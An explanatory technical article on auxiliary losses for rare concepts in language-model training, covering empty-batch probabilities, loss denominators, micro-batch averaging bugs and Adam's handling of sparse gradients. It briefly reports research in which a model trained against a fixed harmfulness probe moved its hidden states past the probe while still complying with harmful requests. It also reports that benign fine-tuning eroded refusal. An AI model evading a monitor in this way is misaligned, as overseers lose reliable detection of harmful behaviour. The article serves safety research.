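# Auxiliary training losses on rare concepts and the problem of batch composition

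## What is an auxiliary loss on a rare concept, and how often is the concept missing from a batch?

An auxiliary loss is an extra term that developers add to a neural network's main training objective to shape something that objective leaves open. A language model's main objective is usually to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model can become good at this while representing a concept such as deception in almost any internal form, including forms that a monitor would struggle to read. AI safety researchers therefore add losses aimed at particular concepts, such as deception, refusal of harmful requests, and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Many of these losses need examples that contain the concept. Training uses small random batches of data, so a rare concept is missing from most batches, and on those steps only the main loss changes the model.

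### Training on minibatches

A network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into an output. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset before each change would be accurate but very slow, so developers use minibatch stochastic gradient descent. At each step, or update, the training program draws a random minibatch (batch for short) of B examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, multiplies it by a small positive number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

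*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that the batch gradient, averaged over all possible batches, equals the gradient over the full dataset. Rare examples therefore get their proper weight in the long run, but not steadily, because an example outside the current batch has no influence on the current step.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer produces an intermediate vector for every token position, called the hidden state, which is often thousands of numbers long. Some concepts correspond to a direction in the space of hidden states, called a concept direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan et al., 2025) finds the direction for refusal with a common method, which averages the hidden states over malicious instructions, subtracts the average over benign instructions, and rescales the difference to length one. Earlier work had shown that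 increasing a hidden state's component along this direction can make a model refuse, and that removing that component makes the model more willing to comply.

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a language model's hidden states. A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes such probes for falsehoods. Each training transcript has a label y, which is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise, and fitting minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)). This loss is small when s has the same sign as y and is far from zero. Fitting changes w and b but not the language model.

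An auxiliary loss enters training by simple addition:

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The weight λ sets how much the extra term counts. Du and colleagues train with a loss of this form. Their extra term penalises changes in how far hidden states extend along the refusal direction, which otherwise drifts during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data). With weights of 0.1 or 0.2, the model typically lost less of its safety and did just as well on the new task. With weights of 1 or 2, it lost even less safety but gained less from the fine-tuning.

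### Regularisers, moving probes and fixed probes

People use the name "auxiliary loss" for arrangements that differ in which numbers move during training.

A regulariser on hidden states rewards or penalises their position directly, without a classifier. One example is circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses as a comparison method against dangerous biological knowledge. It pushes the hidden states on harmful text to be at right angles to those the model originally produced, while keeping the hidden states on benign text (the retain data) where they were.

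A probe trained alongside the model keeps changing as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this method against deception. At each step, the language model Qwen3-14B wrote answers, a dishonesty probe scored the hidden states behind them, and an update moved the model toward lower scores. The probe then trained for a few more steps on labelled honest and dishonest answers to keep up with the model's changes. With a single linear probe, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. The probe penalty was the main training signal, and the added term kept the model close to its original behaviour. A probe can also be trained alongside a model without affecting it, if the program blocks the probe's gradient from reaching the model's parameters.

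With a fixed probe, training changes only the model, and the probe's weights w and b keep their initial values. The same researchers used a fixed harmfulness probe on a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, to test whether the penalty would stop it from complying with harmful requests. The penalty fell to zero, but the measured harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40. The model had moved its hidden states across the probe's boundary and still complied with harmful requests. *Features as Rewards* (2026) similarly uses probes fitted on the original model to reduce invented facts, using the probe score to reward good corrections.

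These arrangements respond differently to a batch without the concept. The part of a regulariser that acts on concept text contributes nothing. A fixed probe can score any text, but the penalty in the Zurich and Tübingen work is zero for every token that scores below −1, and an accurate probe gives most ordinary text a low score. A probe that is still training does receive a gradient, but all its labels are −1, so the update can only push scores down. The refusal penalty of Du and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies to every training example, whether or not the example contains a harmful request.

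### The chance of an empty batch

Call a training example a concept example if it contains the concept and carries a label saying so, and call the share of such examples in the data the prevalence, p. One random draw misses the concept with probability 1 − p. If the B draws are independent, all of them miss it with probability

P(empty batch) = (1 − p)^B

*Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) gives the same formula for rare values in tables of numbers, and notes that the result is close to 1 when B is much smaller than 1/p.

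Suppose one example in a thousand is a concept example (p = 0.001) and the batch size is B = 64. Then 0.999^64 is about 0.938, so 93.8% of batches have no concept examples and 6.2% are concept batches, which have at least one. The mean gap between concept batches is 1/0.062, or about 16 steps, but about 36% of gaps are longer than 16 steps and about 4% are longer than 50. About 97% of concept batches contain a single concept example among 63 others.

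Such a prevalence is realistic. Fraser and Wielopolski (2026), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, labelled fewer than one example in a thousand for each concept they wanted to place. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, trained an image classifier on a dataset whose smallest class had 5 of 10,847 images. With a batch size of 128, about 94% of batches contained no images from that class. Yuan attributes the difficulty of learning such a class to its infrequent updates rather than to noise in individual updates.

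| Batch size B | Empty batches, p = 0.001 | Mean gap | Empty batches, p = 0.0001 | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.2% | 125 steps | 99.9% | 1,250 steps |
| 64 | 93.8% | 16 steps | 99.4% | 157 steps |
| 1,024 | 35.9% | 1.6 steps | 90.3% | 10 steps |

When p × B is well below 1, the share of concept batches is close to p × B, so doubling the batch size roughly halves the gap between them. At larger values of p × B, doubling helps less. Reducing the share of empty batches to 5% requires a B of about 3/p, which is 3,000 examples at a prevalence of 0.001.

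Larger batches can also hurt the main loss. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) compares batches of 1,024, 512 and 256 in a trial run of a Japanese language model with 8 billion parameters, and the smaller batches gave better results for the same amount of text. The developers chose 512 because 256 made poor use of their hardware. But a batch size that suits the main loss can be wrong for the auxiliary loss. For a concept with p = 0.001, going from 1,024 to 512 raises the share of batches without the concept from 36% to 60%.

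### Micro-batches

The auxiliary loss is sometimes computed from fewer than B examples, because a large model's batch rarely fits on one processor and the program has to split it. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) defines the micro-batch size as the number of samples that one device processes in one round of gradient accumulation, which sums gradients over several rounds before changing any parameter. The global batch is all the samples used for one update. For instance, in a small training run in *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (2026), two processors each worked through four micro-batches of eight sequences, which makes 64 sequences per update. With the concept as rare as in the running example, 99.2% of those micro-batches would contain no concept examples. A typical batch that contained the concept would have a single concept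 example in one of its eight micro-batches.

Splitting the batch across devices doesn't matter if the auxiliary loss is a plain sum over examples, because the gradients add up to the same total. It causes problems when the loss compares examples with one another or divides by the number of concept examples present, because each device computes the loss from eight examples instead of 64.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, measured how much batch composition can affect a different auxiliary loss. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, with a loss that encourages an even spread of tokens across the sub-networks. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, counting the tokens sent to each sub-network over 512 sequences instead of 4 raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 41.6 to 43.5. Nearly all of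 the gain remained when they kept the number of tokens small but drew them at random from the whole global batch, so the mix of text mattered more than the amount. That loss acts on every token, so applying the result to rare concepts is an inference.

Qiu and colleagues also report that developers usually fill a micro-batch with text from one domain. This breaks the assumption of independent draws. Drawing without replacement, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* defines minibatches, breaks it too, but the effect is negligible in a large dataset. Clumping always lengthens the gaps between batches that contain the concept. If the concept examples in the running example came ten to a batch, a tenth as many batches would contain them, about 156 steps apart.

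### Why the concept is missing

How often a concept is missing from a batch depends on how rare it is in the data, which depends partly on how broadly the concept is defined. O'Brien and colleagues used a deliberately broad filter that removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, or 8.42% of their pretraining documents. At that prevalence, only 0.4% of batches of 64 would contain no such document. A definition limited to text that would help an attacker would cover far fewer documents. Developers can sample examples of a rare concept more often than chance would, or space them evenly across batches, but if the concept appears in 0.1% of examples (p = 0.001), even spacing still leaves 15 of every 16 batches without one.

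The concept may instead be present without a label. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) divide training data into examples labelled as dangerous, examples labelled as safe, and a remainder that nobody has labelled with confidence. They include the remainder because good labels are expensive at the scale of pretraining and cheap labels are unreliable. One classifier for hazardous biology found 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was actually hazardous biology. For the auxiliary loss, missed labels lower the concept's prevalence. In the running example, if labellers find half of the concept's occurrences, the mean gap grows from 16 steps to 32. The main loss still trains on the half they missed, so the model keeps learning about the concept even on steps where the auxiliary loss is inactive. Developers can pay for better labels or use a method that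 tolerates missing ones. Shilov and colleagues propose a method that steers dangerous knowledge into a removable part of the network, including much of the knowledge from unlabelled material.

Finally, someone may have chosen data that doesn't contain the concept, as when a company fine-tunes a chat model on mathematics problems. Then p is zero, and no batch of any size contains the concept. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless data for 200 steps with batches of eight. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusal of harmful requests in all 21 runs. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, left refusal mostly intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 percentage points. Neither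 dataset contained harmful requests, so the damage must depend on the content of the other examples and on the model being trained. Resampling can't add a concept that the data lacks, so developers have to bring in examples from elsewhere or limit how much fine-tuning changes the model.

In the running example, about fifteen updates pass between one concept batch and the next. These updates use only the main loss, but because all examples share the same parameters, each one can shift the hidden states of concept examples that are not in the batch. The value of an auxiliary loss on a rare concept depends on how the concept's representation changes during those steps, and on whether one labelled example every sixteen steps is enough to correct it.

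## How should the loss be averaged when most batches contain no example?

To compute an auxiliary loss for a batch, the training program adds up the losses of the concept examples and divides the sum, usually by either the batch size B or the number K of concept examples in the batch. If every example contained the concept, K would equal B and the choice wouldn't matter. For a rare concept, K is usually zero, and the choice can change the strength of the auxiliary loss more than sixtyfold.

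### Dividing by the batch size

Suppose every concept example has the same gradient g. Dividing by B then gives a batch gradient of (K/B) × g. With independent draws, K has mean pB and variance p(1 − p)B, so the batch gradient has mean p × g. This equals the concept's contribution to the gradient over the full dataset, which means that the estimate is unbiased. Its standard deviation is g × sqrt(p(1 − p)/B), and dividing that by the mean gives

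standard deviation / mean = sqrt((1 − p) / (pB))

In the running example this ratio is sqrt(0.999/0.064), or about 4. The concept gradient is zero in empty batches and g/64, or 15.6 times its mean, in nearly all the others. Gradients also differ between real concept examples, which adds noise. If they have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the term 1 − p in the formula becomes 1 − p + σ²/μ², and with σ equal to μ the ratio rises from 4 to 5.6.

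The noise averages out over many steps. After 1,000 steps training has used about 64 concept examples, and the ratio for the summed gradient is down to about 0.13, provided the model hasn't changed much in the meantime. Larger batches reduce the noise per step, but slowly: halving the ratio takes four times the batch size, and getting it down to 1 takes a batch of about 1/p, or 1,000 examples. (All of this describes plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser most language-model developers use, rescales gradients and responds differently to rare ones.)

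Kokkinos encountered this noise in *UberNet* (2016), an image network that learned seven tasks at once from datasets with labels for only some of the tasks. With batches of 10 or 20 images, a task sometimes had few labelled images or none, and training became erratic. Batches of 50 or more helped but were slow. Kokkinos then gave each task a counter for its labelled images and summed the task's gradients until the count was high enough (2 for object detection, 10 for the other tasks) before updating the task's own parameters.

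Waiting is less attractive for a concept as rare as the one in the running example. Collecting ten concept examples takes about 156 steps, so the oldest gradients in the sum would come from a model about that many updates out of date. Kokkinos also delayed updates only for parameters that served a single task, and updated the shared ones every 30 images, whereas an auxiliary loss on hidden states acts mainly on shared parameters. *Multi-task learning on partially labeled datasets via invariant/equivariant semi-supervised learning* (2026) describes some later multi-task work that trains on the outputs of single-task models where labels are missing. This fills in missing labels but doesn't help when a batch has no examples of the concept.

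### Dividing by the number of concept examples

Dividing by K gives the average gradient of the concept examples in the batch. For any nonzero K, the expected value of this average is the mean gradient over all concept examples. If the program skips the auxiliary term in empty batches, the concept's average weight over training is the probability that a batch contains at least one concept example, 1 − (1 − p)^B. Dividing by B instead gives the concept an average weight of p. The table compares the two rules for p = 0.001, where "noise" is the ratio of standard deviation to mean when all concept gradients are equal.

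| Batch size B | Average weight, dividing by B | Average weight, dividing by K | Ratio of weights | Noise, dividing by B | Noise, dividing by K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 62 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.401 | 401 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.641 | 641 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Dividing by K changes the scale of the loss but barely reduces the noise at small batch sizes, because almost all of the noise comes from whether the batch contains the concept. For a fixed batch size and prevalence, a developer can undo the change in scale by choosing another λ, as Kokkinos noted for the task weights in UberNet.

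When the loss is divided by K, raising the batch size from 64 to 1,024 makes the concept term about ten times stronger on average, even though λ is unchanged. A tenfold change can matter a great deal, as it did for the refusal penalty of Du and colleagues.

A developer can avoid this by dividing by the expected count, pB, which gives the concept an average weight of 1 at any batch size. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) describes a similar choice between two estimators for batches where the developer controls the number of examples in each class. One uses the batch's own label counts and works only if none of them is zero. The other uses expected frequencies and always works, but may have higher variance. In the running example the extra variance is negligible (a ratio of 3.95 against 3.89), so the expected count looks like the better denominator, though it requires a reasonable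 estimate of p.

Dividing by K also makes an example's weight depend on which other examples are in its batch. A lone concept example gets the full weight, and two in the same batch get half each. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) discuss a related effect in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*. Their method trains a second network to give more weight to examples from groups on which a classifier does badly, and it rescales the weights to sum to one within each batch. With a batch size of 1, every example gets a weight of 1, so the method becomes ordinary training. They found that at commonly used batch sizes, the rescaling worked well and was generally more stable than their alternative. Their loss covers every example, so their denominator, unlike K, is never zero.

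With a rare concept, K is zero in most batches, and dividing zero by zero gives the floating-point value NaN ("not a number"). If a NaN gets into the total loss, a single update can turn every parameter into NaN, so programs need an explicit safeguard. *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019), which learns how much each training example should count, adds a positive constant to the denominator only when all the weights in a batch are zero. *Hakken* (2026), which predicts future scientific discoveries, always adds a small constant to a weighted count of examples, because the density of positive labels varies a lot between its batches. Both safeguards prevent the NaN, but the average weight still depends on the batch size.

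### Averages of averages

Splitting the batch across devices can also make the denominator wrong. Suppose one device's micro-batch has a single concept example with a loss of 4, and another's has three concept examples with a loss of 2 each. The mean over all four examples is 10/4 = 2.5. If each device takes its own mean, the results are 4 and 2, which average to 3 because the single example gets half the weight instead of a quarter.

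For a rare concept the distortion is larger, because most micro-batches have no concept examples. Suppose the running example's batch of 64 is split across eight devices, with eight examples on each. If each device divides by its own K and counts an empty micro-batch as zero, and the program averages the eight results, the concept's average weight is 1 − 0.999^8, or 0.008. On a single device it would be 0.062, so splitting the batch makes the auxiliary loss almost eight times weaker.

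This mistake existed for years in the main loss of widely used training libraries. Someone reported it in 2021, and Daniel and Michael Han (2024), who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, described it in *Bugs in LLM Training*. They trained on 16 examples per update and used gradient accumulation to split each batch into different numbers of micro-batches. The more they split the batch, the higher the training loss was. Accumulating in higher precision gave the same result, so rounding errors did not seem to be the cause. When they removed the denominator from the loss, all the curves matched. The libraries had been averaging the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch and then averaging those averages, although the micro-batches had different numbers of tokens. The fix is to count the tokens in the whole batch first and divide the summed loss by that count.

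The Hans worked with Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library, to correct its training code within days. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* documentation, the code now counts the prediction targets across all micro-batches of an update and can pass this number to a custom loss function. If the custom function doesn't accept the number, the code divides the loss by the number of accumulation steps, and a loss that is already a mean becomes a mean of means again. The number counts prediction targets for the main loss, not concept examples, so a developer who wants to divide by K has to count K separately over the whole batch.

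*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, generally summed the token losses instead of averaging them, and adjusted the learning rate to suit. A sum is the same however the program splits the batch, but it grows with the batch size.

Some libraries still had the error after it was discovered. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that verl had corrected it only in November 2025, and that OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it. They explain that the code came from pretraining, where developers pack text so that every device has the same number of tokens, which makes the two averages equal. In fine-tuning, lengths vary, so the error affects almost every step. Correcting it raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score on six tests only from 48.3 to 49.1, which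 is within the variation between runs. With a second bug also fixed, the correction raised the score from 53.4 to 54.0. Token counts differ only moderately between micro-batches, whereas counts of a rare concept are usually zero and occasionally one. The same error should therefore distort a concept loss much more, though Limozin and colleagues didn't test that.

The second bug did more harm. DeepSpeed, another widely used library, can keep the optimiser in ordinary memory to save space on the graphics processor. When it did so, the optimiser received only the gradients of the first micro-batch. Fixing this alone raised the average score from 48.3 to 53.4. Such a bug would also discard most examples of a rare concept. In the running example with eight micro-batches, the mean gap between updates that use a concept example would grow from 16 steps to 125, and the problem might not be visible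 in the main loss curve.

Developers also have to decide whether to average over tokens or over whole examples. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this choice in reinforcement learning. Averaging over all tokens gives a 1,000-token answer ten times the weight of a 100-token answer, while averaging within each answer first gives them equal weight. Two runs that differ only in this choice can drift toward concise or rambling answers. Similarly, a concept loss averaged over tokens would mostly reflect the longest concept documents.

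### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

For a loss that is a plain sum over examples, a wrong denominator mainly changes the strength. Other losses apply a non-linear formula to a statistic of the batch, such as an average, and for these it matters which examples go into the statistic. The clearest large-scale evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who studied the load-balancing loss of mixture-of-experts models. A small network called the router gives each sub-network, or expert, a probability for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest. Left alone, routers tend to favour a few experts, which then receive most of the training. The usual remedy is to add the loss

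load-balancing loss = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives to expert i. The loss equals 1 when the router uses all experts evenly and rises when it concentrates tokens on a few.

Suppose a model has two experts, and its router sends all program code to one and all French text to the other. One micro-batch is entirely code and the other entirely French. Over both micro-batches together, f and P are 0.5 for each expert, so the loss is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. Within the code micro-batch, f and P are 1 for one expert and 0 for the other, so the loss is 2. The French micro-batch also gives 2. Computing the loss per micro-batch therefore gives the highest possible loss to a router that balances its experts perfectly overall.

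Most open-source training frameworks computed the load-balancing loss separately for each micro-batch. Because a micro-batch holds only a few sequences, often from one domain, the loss pushed the router to spread each domain over all the experts, and they couldn't specialise. Qiu and colleagues made the devices share their token counts before computing the loss. This takes little communication, since each device shares only one number per expert. When the devices couldn't process the whole global batch at once, they added up the counts in a buffer over successive micro-batches until the next update.

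They trained models of three sizes. Each comparison below keeps the global batch the same and changes only the number of sequences used to compute the token counts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better.

| Total parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | Sequences counted | Perplexity | GSM8K mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion (0.6 billion) | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
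| 3.4 billion (0.6 billion) | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion (2.5 billion) | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion (6.6 billion) | 120 billion | 8 → 128, with buffer | 5.862 → 5.779 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

The experts also became more specialised with global counts. Many experts' selection frequencies exceeded 0.2 on mathematics, whereas none exceeded 0.15 on mathematics or code with micro-batch counts. With global counts, several kinds of Chinese text also shared many of their most-used experts. Qiu and colleagues judged specialisation mainly by these frequencies and tested only pretraining.

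Changing the loss weight λ didn't solve the problem. For the 3.4-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the micro-batch loss improved perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and reducing it to an eighth of its original value gave 8.159. In runs of 100,000 steps, counting over 2 sequences throughout gave a perplexity of 7.383, and counting over 512 throughout gave 7.199. Switching from 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, little more than half of the possible gain, probably because routing settles early in training. Global counts made each step about 6% slower for the largest model, mostly because the load within each micro-batch was less even.

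*φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why the scope matters. If a loss applies a non-linear function to a batch average, its expected value differs from the function of the true average. When the function is a square, the difference is the variance of the batch average, so the loss also penalises variation between batches, which is greater when batches are small. Chen and colleagues replace the batch statistic with a running average over recent batches. In a model with 986 million active parameters, their method with a batch size of 32 scored slightly higher than the standard loss with a batch size of 512 on all three tests they report.

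Global counts can also keep load balancing from conflicting with another training goal. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) restricted all the tokens of a document to a shared pool of experts, so that users could later run only the experts for their subject. Balancing within micro-batches spread each document over many experts and made training unstable, and global counts fixed this. Many developers have moved away from micro-batch balancing. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists Qwen3 as using global counts, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL as balancing without an auxiliary loss. But the auxiliary loss in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) still uses each device's local batch.

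### From load balancing to rare concepts

The bias that Chen and colleagues describe applies to any concept loss computed from a batch average. Suppose a developer penalises the squared distance between a target vector t and the average hidden state of the batch's concept examples. If the hidden states of all concept examples have mean m and total variance s², the expected penalty for K concept examples is |m − t|² + s²/K. In the running example K is almost always 1 when it isn't zero, so the penalty includes all of s². It pushes every concept example toward t, although the developer only meant to move their average there. As with load balancing, no choice of λ removes the extra term. Losses that compare pairs of concept examples can't be computed at all when a batch contains only one.

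Sharing statistics between devices helps a rare concept much less than it helped load balancing. Every token contributes to the load-balancing loss, so counting across more devices always adds more varied text. But in the running example, most batches contain no concept example even when all devices share their statistics. The harm is also different, because micro-batch balancing constrained the router too tightly at every step, whereas an empty batch puts no constraint on the concept. The perplexity gains that Qiu and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence of how much a concept loss would gain from global statistics.

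Running averages have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues got their best results when the newest batch made up 60 to 70% of the average, so the last three batches accounted for nearly all of it. In the running example, three consecutive batches contain no concept example 83% of the time. An average over ten concept examples would have to cover about 156 steps, and its oldest hidden states would come from an earlier version of the model.

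## What does the optimiser do with a gradient that arrives only now and then?

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. With plain gradient descent, a concept that supplies a gradient in one batch out of 16 moves the model a sixteenth as far as it would if it supplied one in every batch. Adam sets a separate step size for each parameter based on that parameter's recent gradients. This can recover part of the lost movement, but mostly in parameters that the main loss doesn't use.

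### Adam's two running averages

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the method with two running averages for each parameter. If g_t is the parameter's gradient at step t, then

m_t = β₁ × m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) × g_t

v_t = β₂ × v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) × g_t²

change in parameter = −α × m_t / (√v_t + ε)

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first average, m, smooths the gradient, and the second, v, tracks its squared size. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this early in training. With the default settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m reflects roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000.

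Because Adam divides by √v, multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by a constant barely changes its updates. A parameter with a steady gradient moves by about α per step, whatever the gradient's size.

### One gradient every k steps

Suppose that only the concept loss affects a certain parameter, which has a gradient of g every k steps and zero in between. Each g adds 0.1g to m, then 0.09g at the next step, then 0.081g, and these contributions add up to g. Meanwhile v settles near g²/k, the average squared gradient. The total movement per cycle is therefore about

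α × g / √(g²/k) = √k × α

In the running example k is about 16, so Adam moves the parameter by 4α per cycle, compared with 16α if the gradient came at every step. This is a reduction by a factor of 4, compared with a factor of 16 for plain gradient descent. About a third of the movement comes more than ten steps after the concept batch, when the gradient is slightly out of date.

The scale of g cancels, so this movement doesn't depend on λ or on whether the loss is divided by the batch size or by the number of concept examples.

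The √k rule fails once the gap is longer than Adam's memory. After a very long gap, v is almost zero, and a new gradient makes m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g². The next step is 0.1α/√0.001, or about 3.2α. Kingma and Ba give this as the largest possible step, α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), which occurs when a parameter's gradient has been zero at every earlier step. Momentum brings the total movement to about 32α, and a longer gap can't increase it.

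Many language models have used a shorter memory. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as using β₂ = 0.95, so v reflects only about the last 20 steps. The limit is then 5.8α. The table assumes evenly spaced gradients. With a batch size of 64, the mean gap is 16 steps at a prevalence of 0.001 and 157 steps at 0.0001.

| Gap k | Movement over k steps with a gradient at every step | One gradient per gap, β₂ = 0.999 | One gradient per gap, β₂ = 0.95 |
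|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16α | 4.0α | 3.9α |
| 157 | 157α | 12α | 5.8α |
| 1,000 | 1,000α | 25α | 5.8α |
| 10,000 | 10,000α | 32α | 5.8α |

Kingma and Ba tested a similar case by training a simple classifier on film reviews, representing each review by which of the 10,000 most frequent words it contained. Every word has its own weight, so a rare word's weight gets a gradient only when that word appears. Adam learned as fast as AdaGrad, an earlier method that works well with such gradients, and AdaGrad beat gradient descent with momentum by a large margin.

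### Parameters that the main loss also uses

The boost mostly disappears in the shared parameters on which an auxiliary loss on hidden states mainly acts. Suppose the main loss gives such a parameter a gradient of typical size s at every step. Then v is about s² + g²/k, and the concept moves the parameter by about

α × g / √(s² + g²/k)

per cycle. If g equals s, this is 0.97α, compared with 4α in a parameter that only the concept uses. When g is much smaller than s, the main loss sets the denominator almost alone, and rarity costs the full factor of 16, as in plain gradient descent.

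Raising λ now helps, but with diminishing returns. If g is ten times s, the concept moves the parameter by 3.7α per cycle, close to the limit of 4α. The concept gradients also make √v about 2.7 times larger, which shrinks the main loss's steps in that parameter by the same factor. Raising λ further would mostly slow progress on the main loss.

A probe trained alongside the model doesn't get the full boost either, even though the main loss sends no gradient to its weights. Every batch contains examples without the concept, and their gradients keep v up between concept batches.

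### Can Adam settle in the wrong place?

A rare gradient can move the model too slowly. With Adam, a parameter can also move in the wrong direction when rare, large gradients oppose common, small ones. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) proved this with a simple example in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*.

Their example has a single parameter x, which must stay between −1 and 1. In one version, the gradient is 1,010 at one step in every 101 and −10 at the other 100. The gradients over a cycle add up to 1,010 − 1,000 = 10, so the loss is lowest at x = −1, and plain gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate gets there. Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 went to x = +1, where the loss is highest. It did the same when the large gradient came at random, with probability 0.01 per step.

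This happens because the denominator changes during the cycle. The large gradient raises √v to about 127 and moves x by about 8α in the right direction. By the end of the cycle, √v has fallen to about 77. The hundred small gradients are therefore divided by smaller values, and together they move x by about 10α in the wrong direction.

For a rare concept, this could happen in a parameter where the concept loss occasionally pulls strongly one way while the main loss constantly pulls weakly the other way. In the running example, concept batches are 16 steps apart. With β₂ = 0.999, √v falls by less than 1% between them, so the distortion is negligible. With β₂ = 0.95, it can fall by about a third if the concept gradients dominate v. Even then, Adam moves the parameter in the wrong direction only if the two pulls nearly cancel.

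Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, a variant that divides by the square root of the largest v so far. The denominator can never shrink, and in their example x goes to −1. AMSGrad also reached a lower loss than Adam on two image-classification tasks. However, Tran and Le (2019) found an error in its convergence proof and gave several fixes in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*. *Two Sides of One Coin* (2023) proves that a simplified version of AMSGrad can become arbitrarily slow if gradient size is unlimited, because large past gradients keep the steps small. With a rare concept, one extremely large gradient could slow updates to a shared parameter for the rest of training. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still seems to be more widely used.

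In *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that the counterexample reverses the usual order of work. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then construct a problem on which Adam fails, with a longer cycle for a longer memory, whereas developers choose the settings for a problem they already have. Zhang and colleagues prove a result compatible with the counterexample: for a fixed problem, Adam gets close to a point where the gradient is zero if β₂ is high enough and β₁ is below √β₂. The required β₂ rises with the number of batches in the dataset, and the proof requires values extremely close to 1, so it doesn't cover the settings that developers use. Zhang and colleagues describe their threshold as sufficient, not necessary.

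The practical advice is to raise β₂ when batches are small. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for this from language models. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 512, and 0.95 at 2,048 and above. The paper also cites a rule of thumb that when the batch size changes from B₁ to B₂, β₂ should become β₂^(B₂/B₁), which keeps Adam's memory roughly constant when measured in examples. In the running example, β₂ = 0.95 gives a memory of about 1,300 examples, including one or two of the concept, while β₂ = 0.999 gives 64,000, including about 64 of the concept. The higher setting is therefore safer for a rare concept, though Zhang and colleagues caution that 0.999 can do worse than 0.95 where 0.95 already works.

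Heilman and Mohanty closed a gap in the original result with a counterexample that works for every choice of β₁ and β₂. Its gradients are 2 + δ, −1 and −1 in turn, and it extends to the newer optimiser Muon. The effect in this example is small, though, because δ has to be small and Adam's excess loss per step is only 2δ/3.

### Rare words

The best experimental evidence on how Adam handles rare targets comes from ordinary language modelling, where the target is the next word. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared Adam with gradient descent by training a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. They sorted the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens by frequency and split it into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Adam reduced the loss in every group, but gradient descent made little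 or no progress on the rare ones. After 15,000 steps, gradient descent's loss on the rarest group was still higher than at the start.

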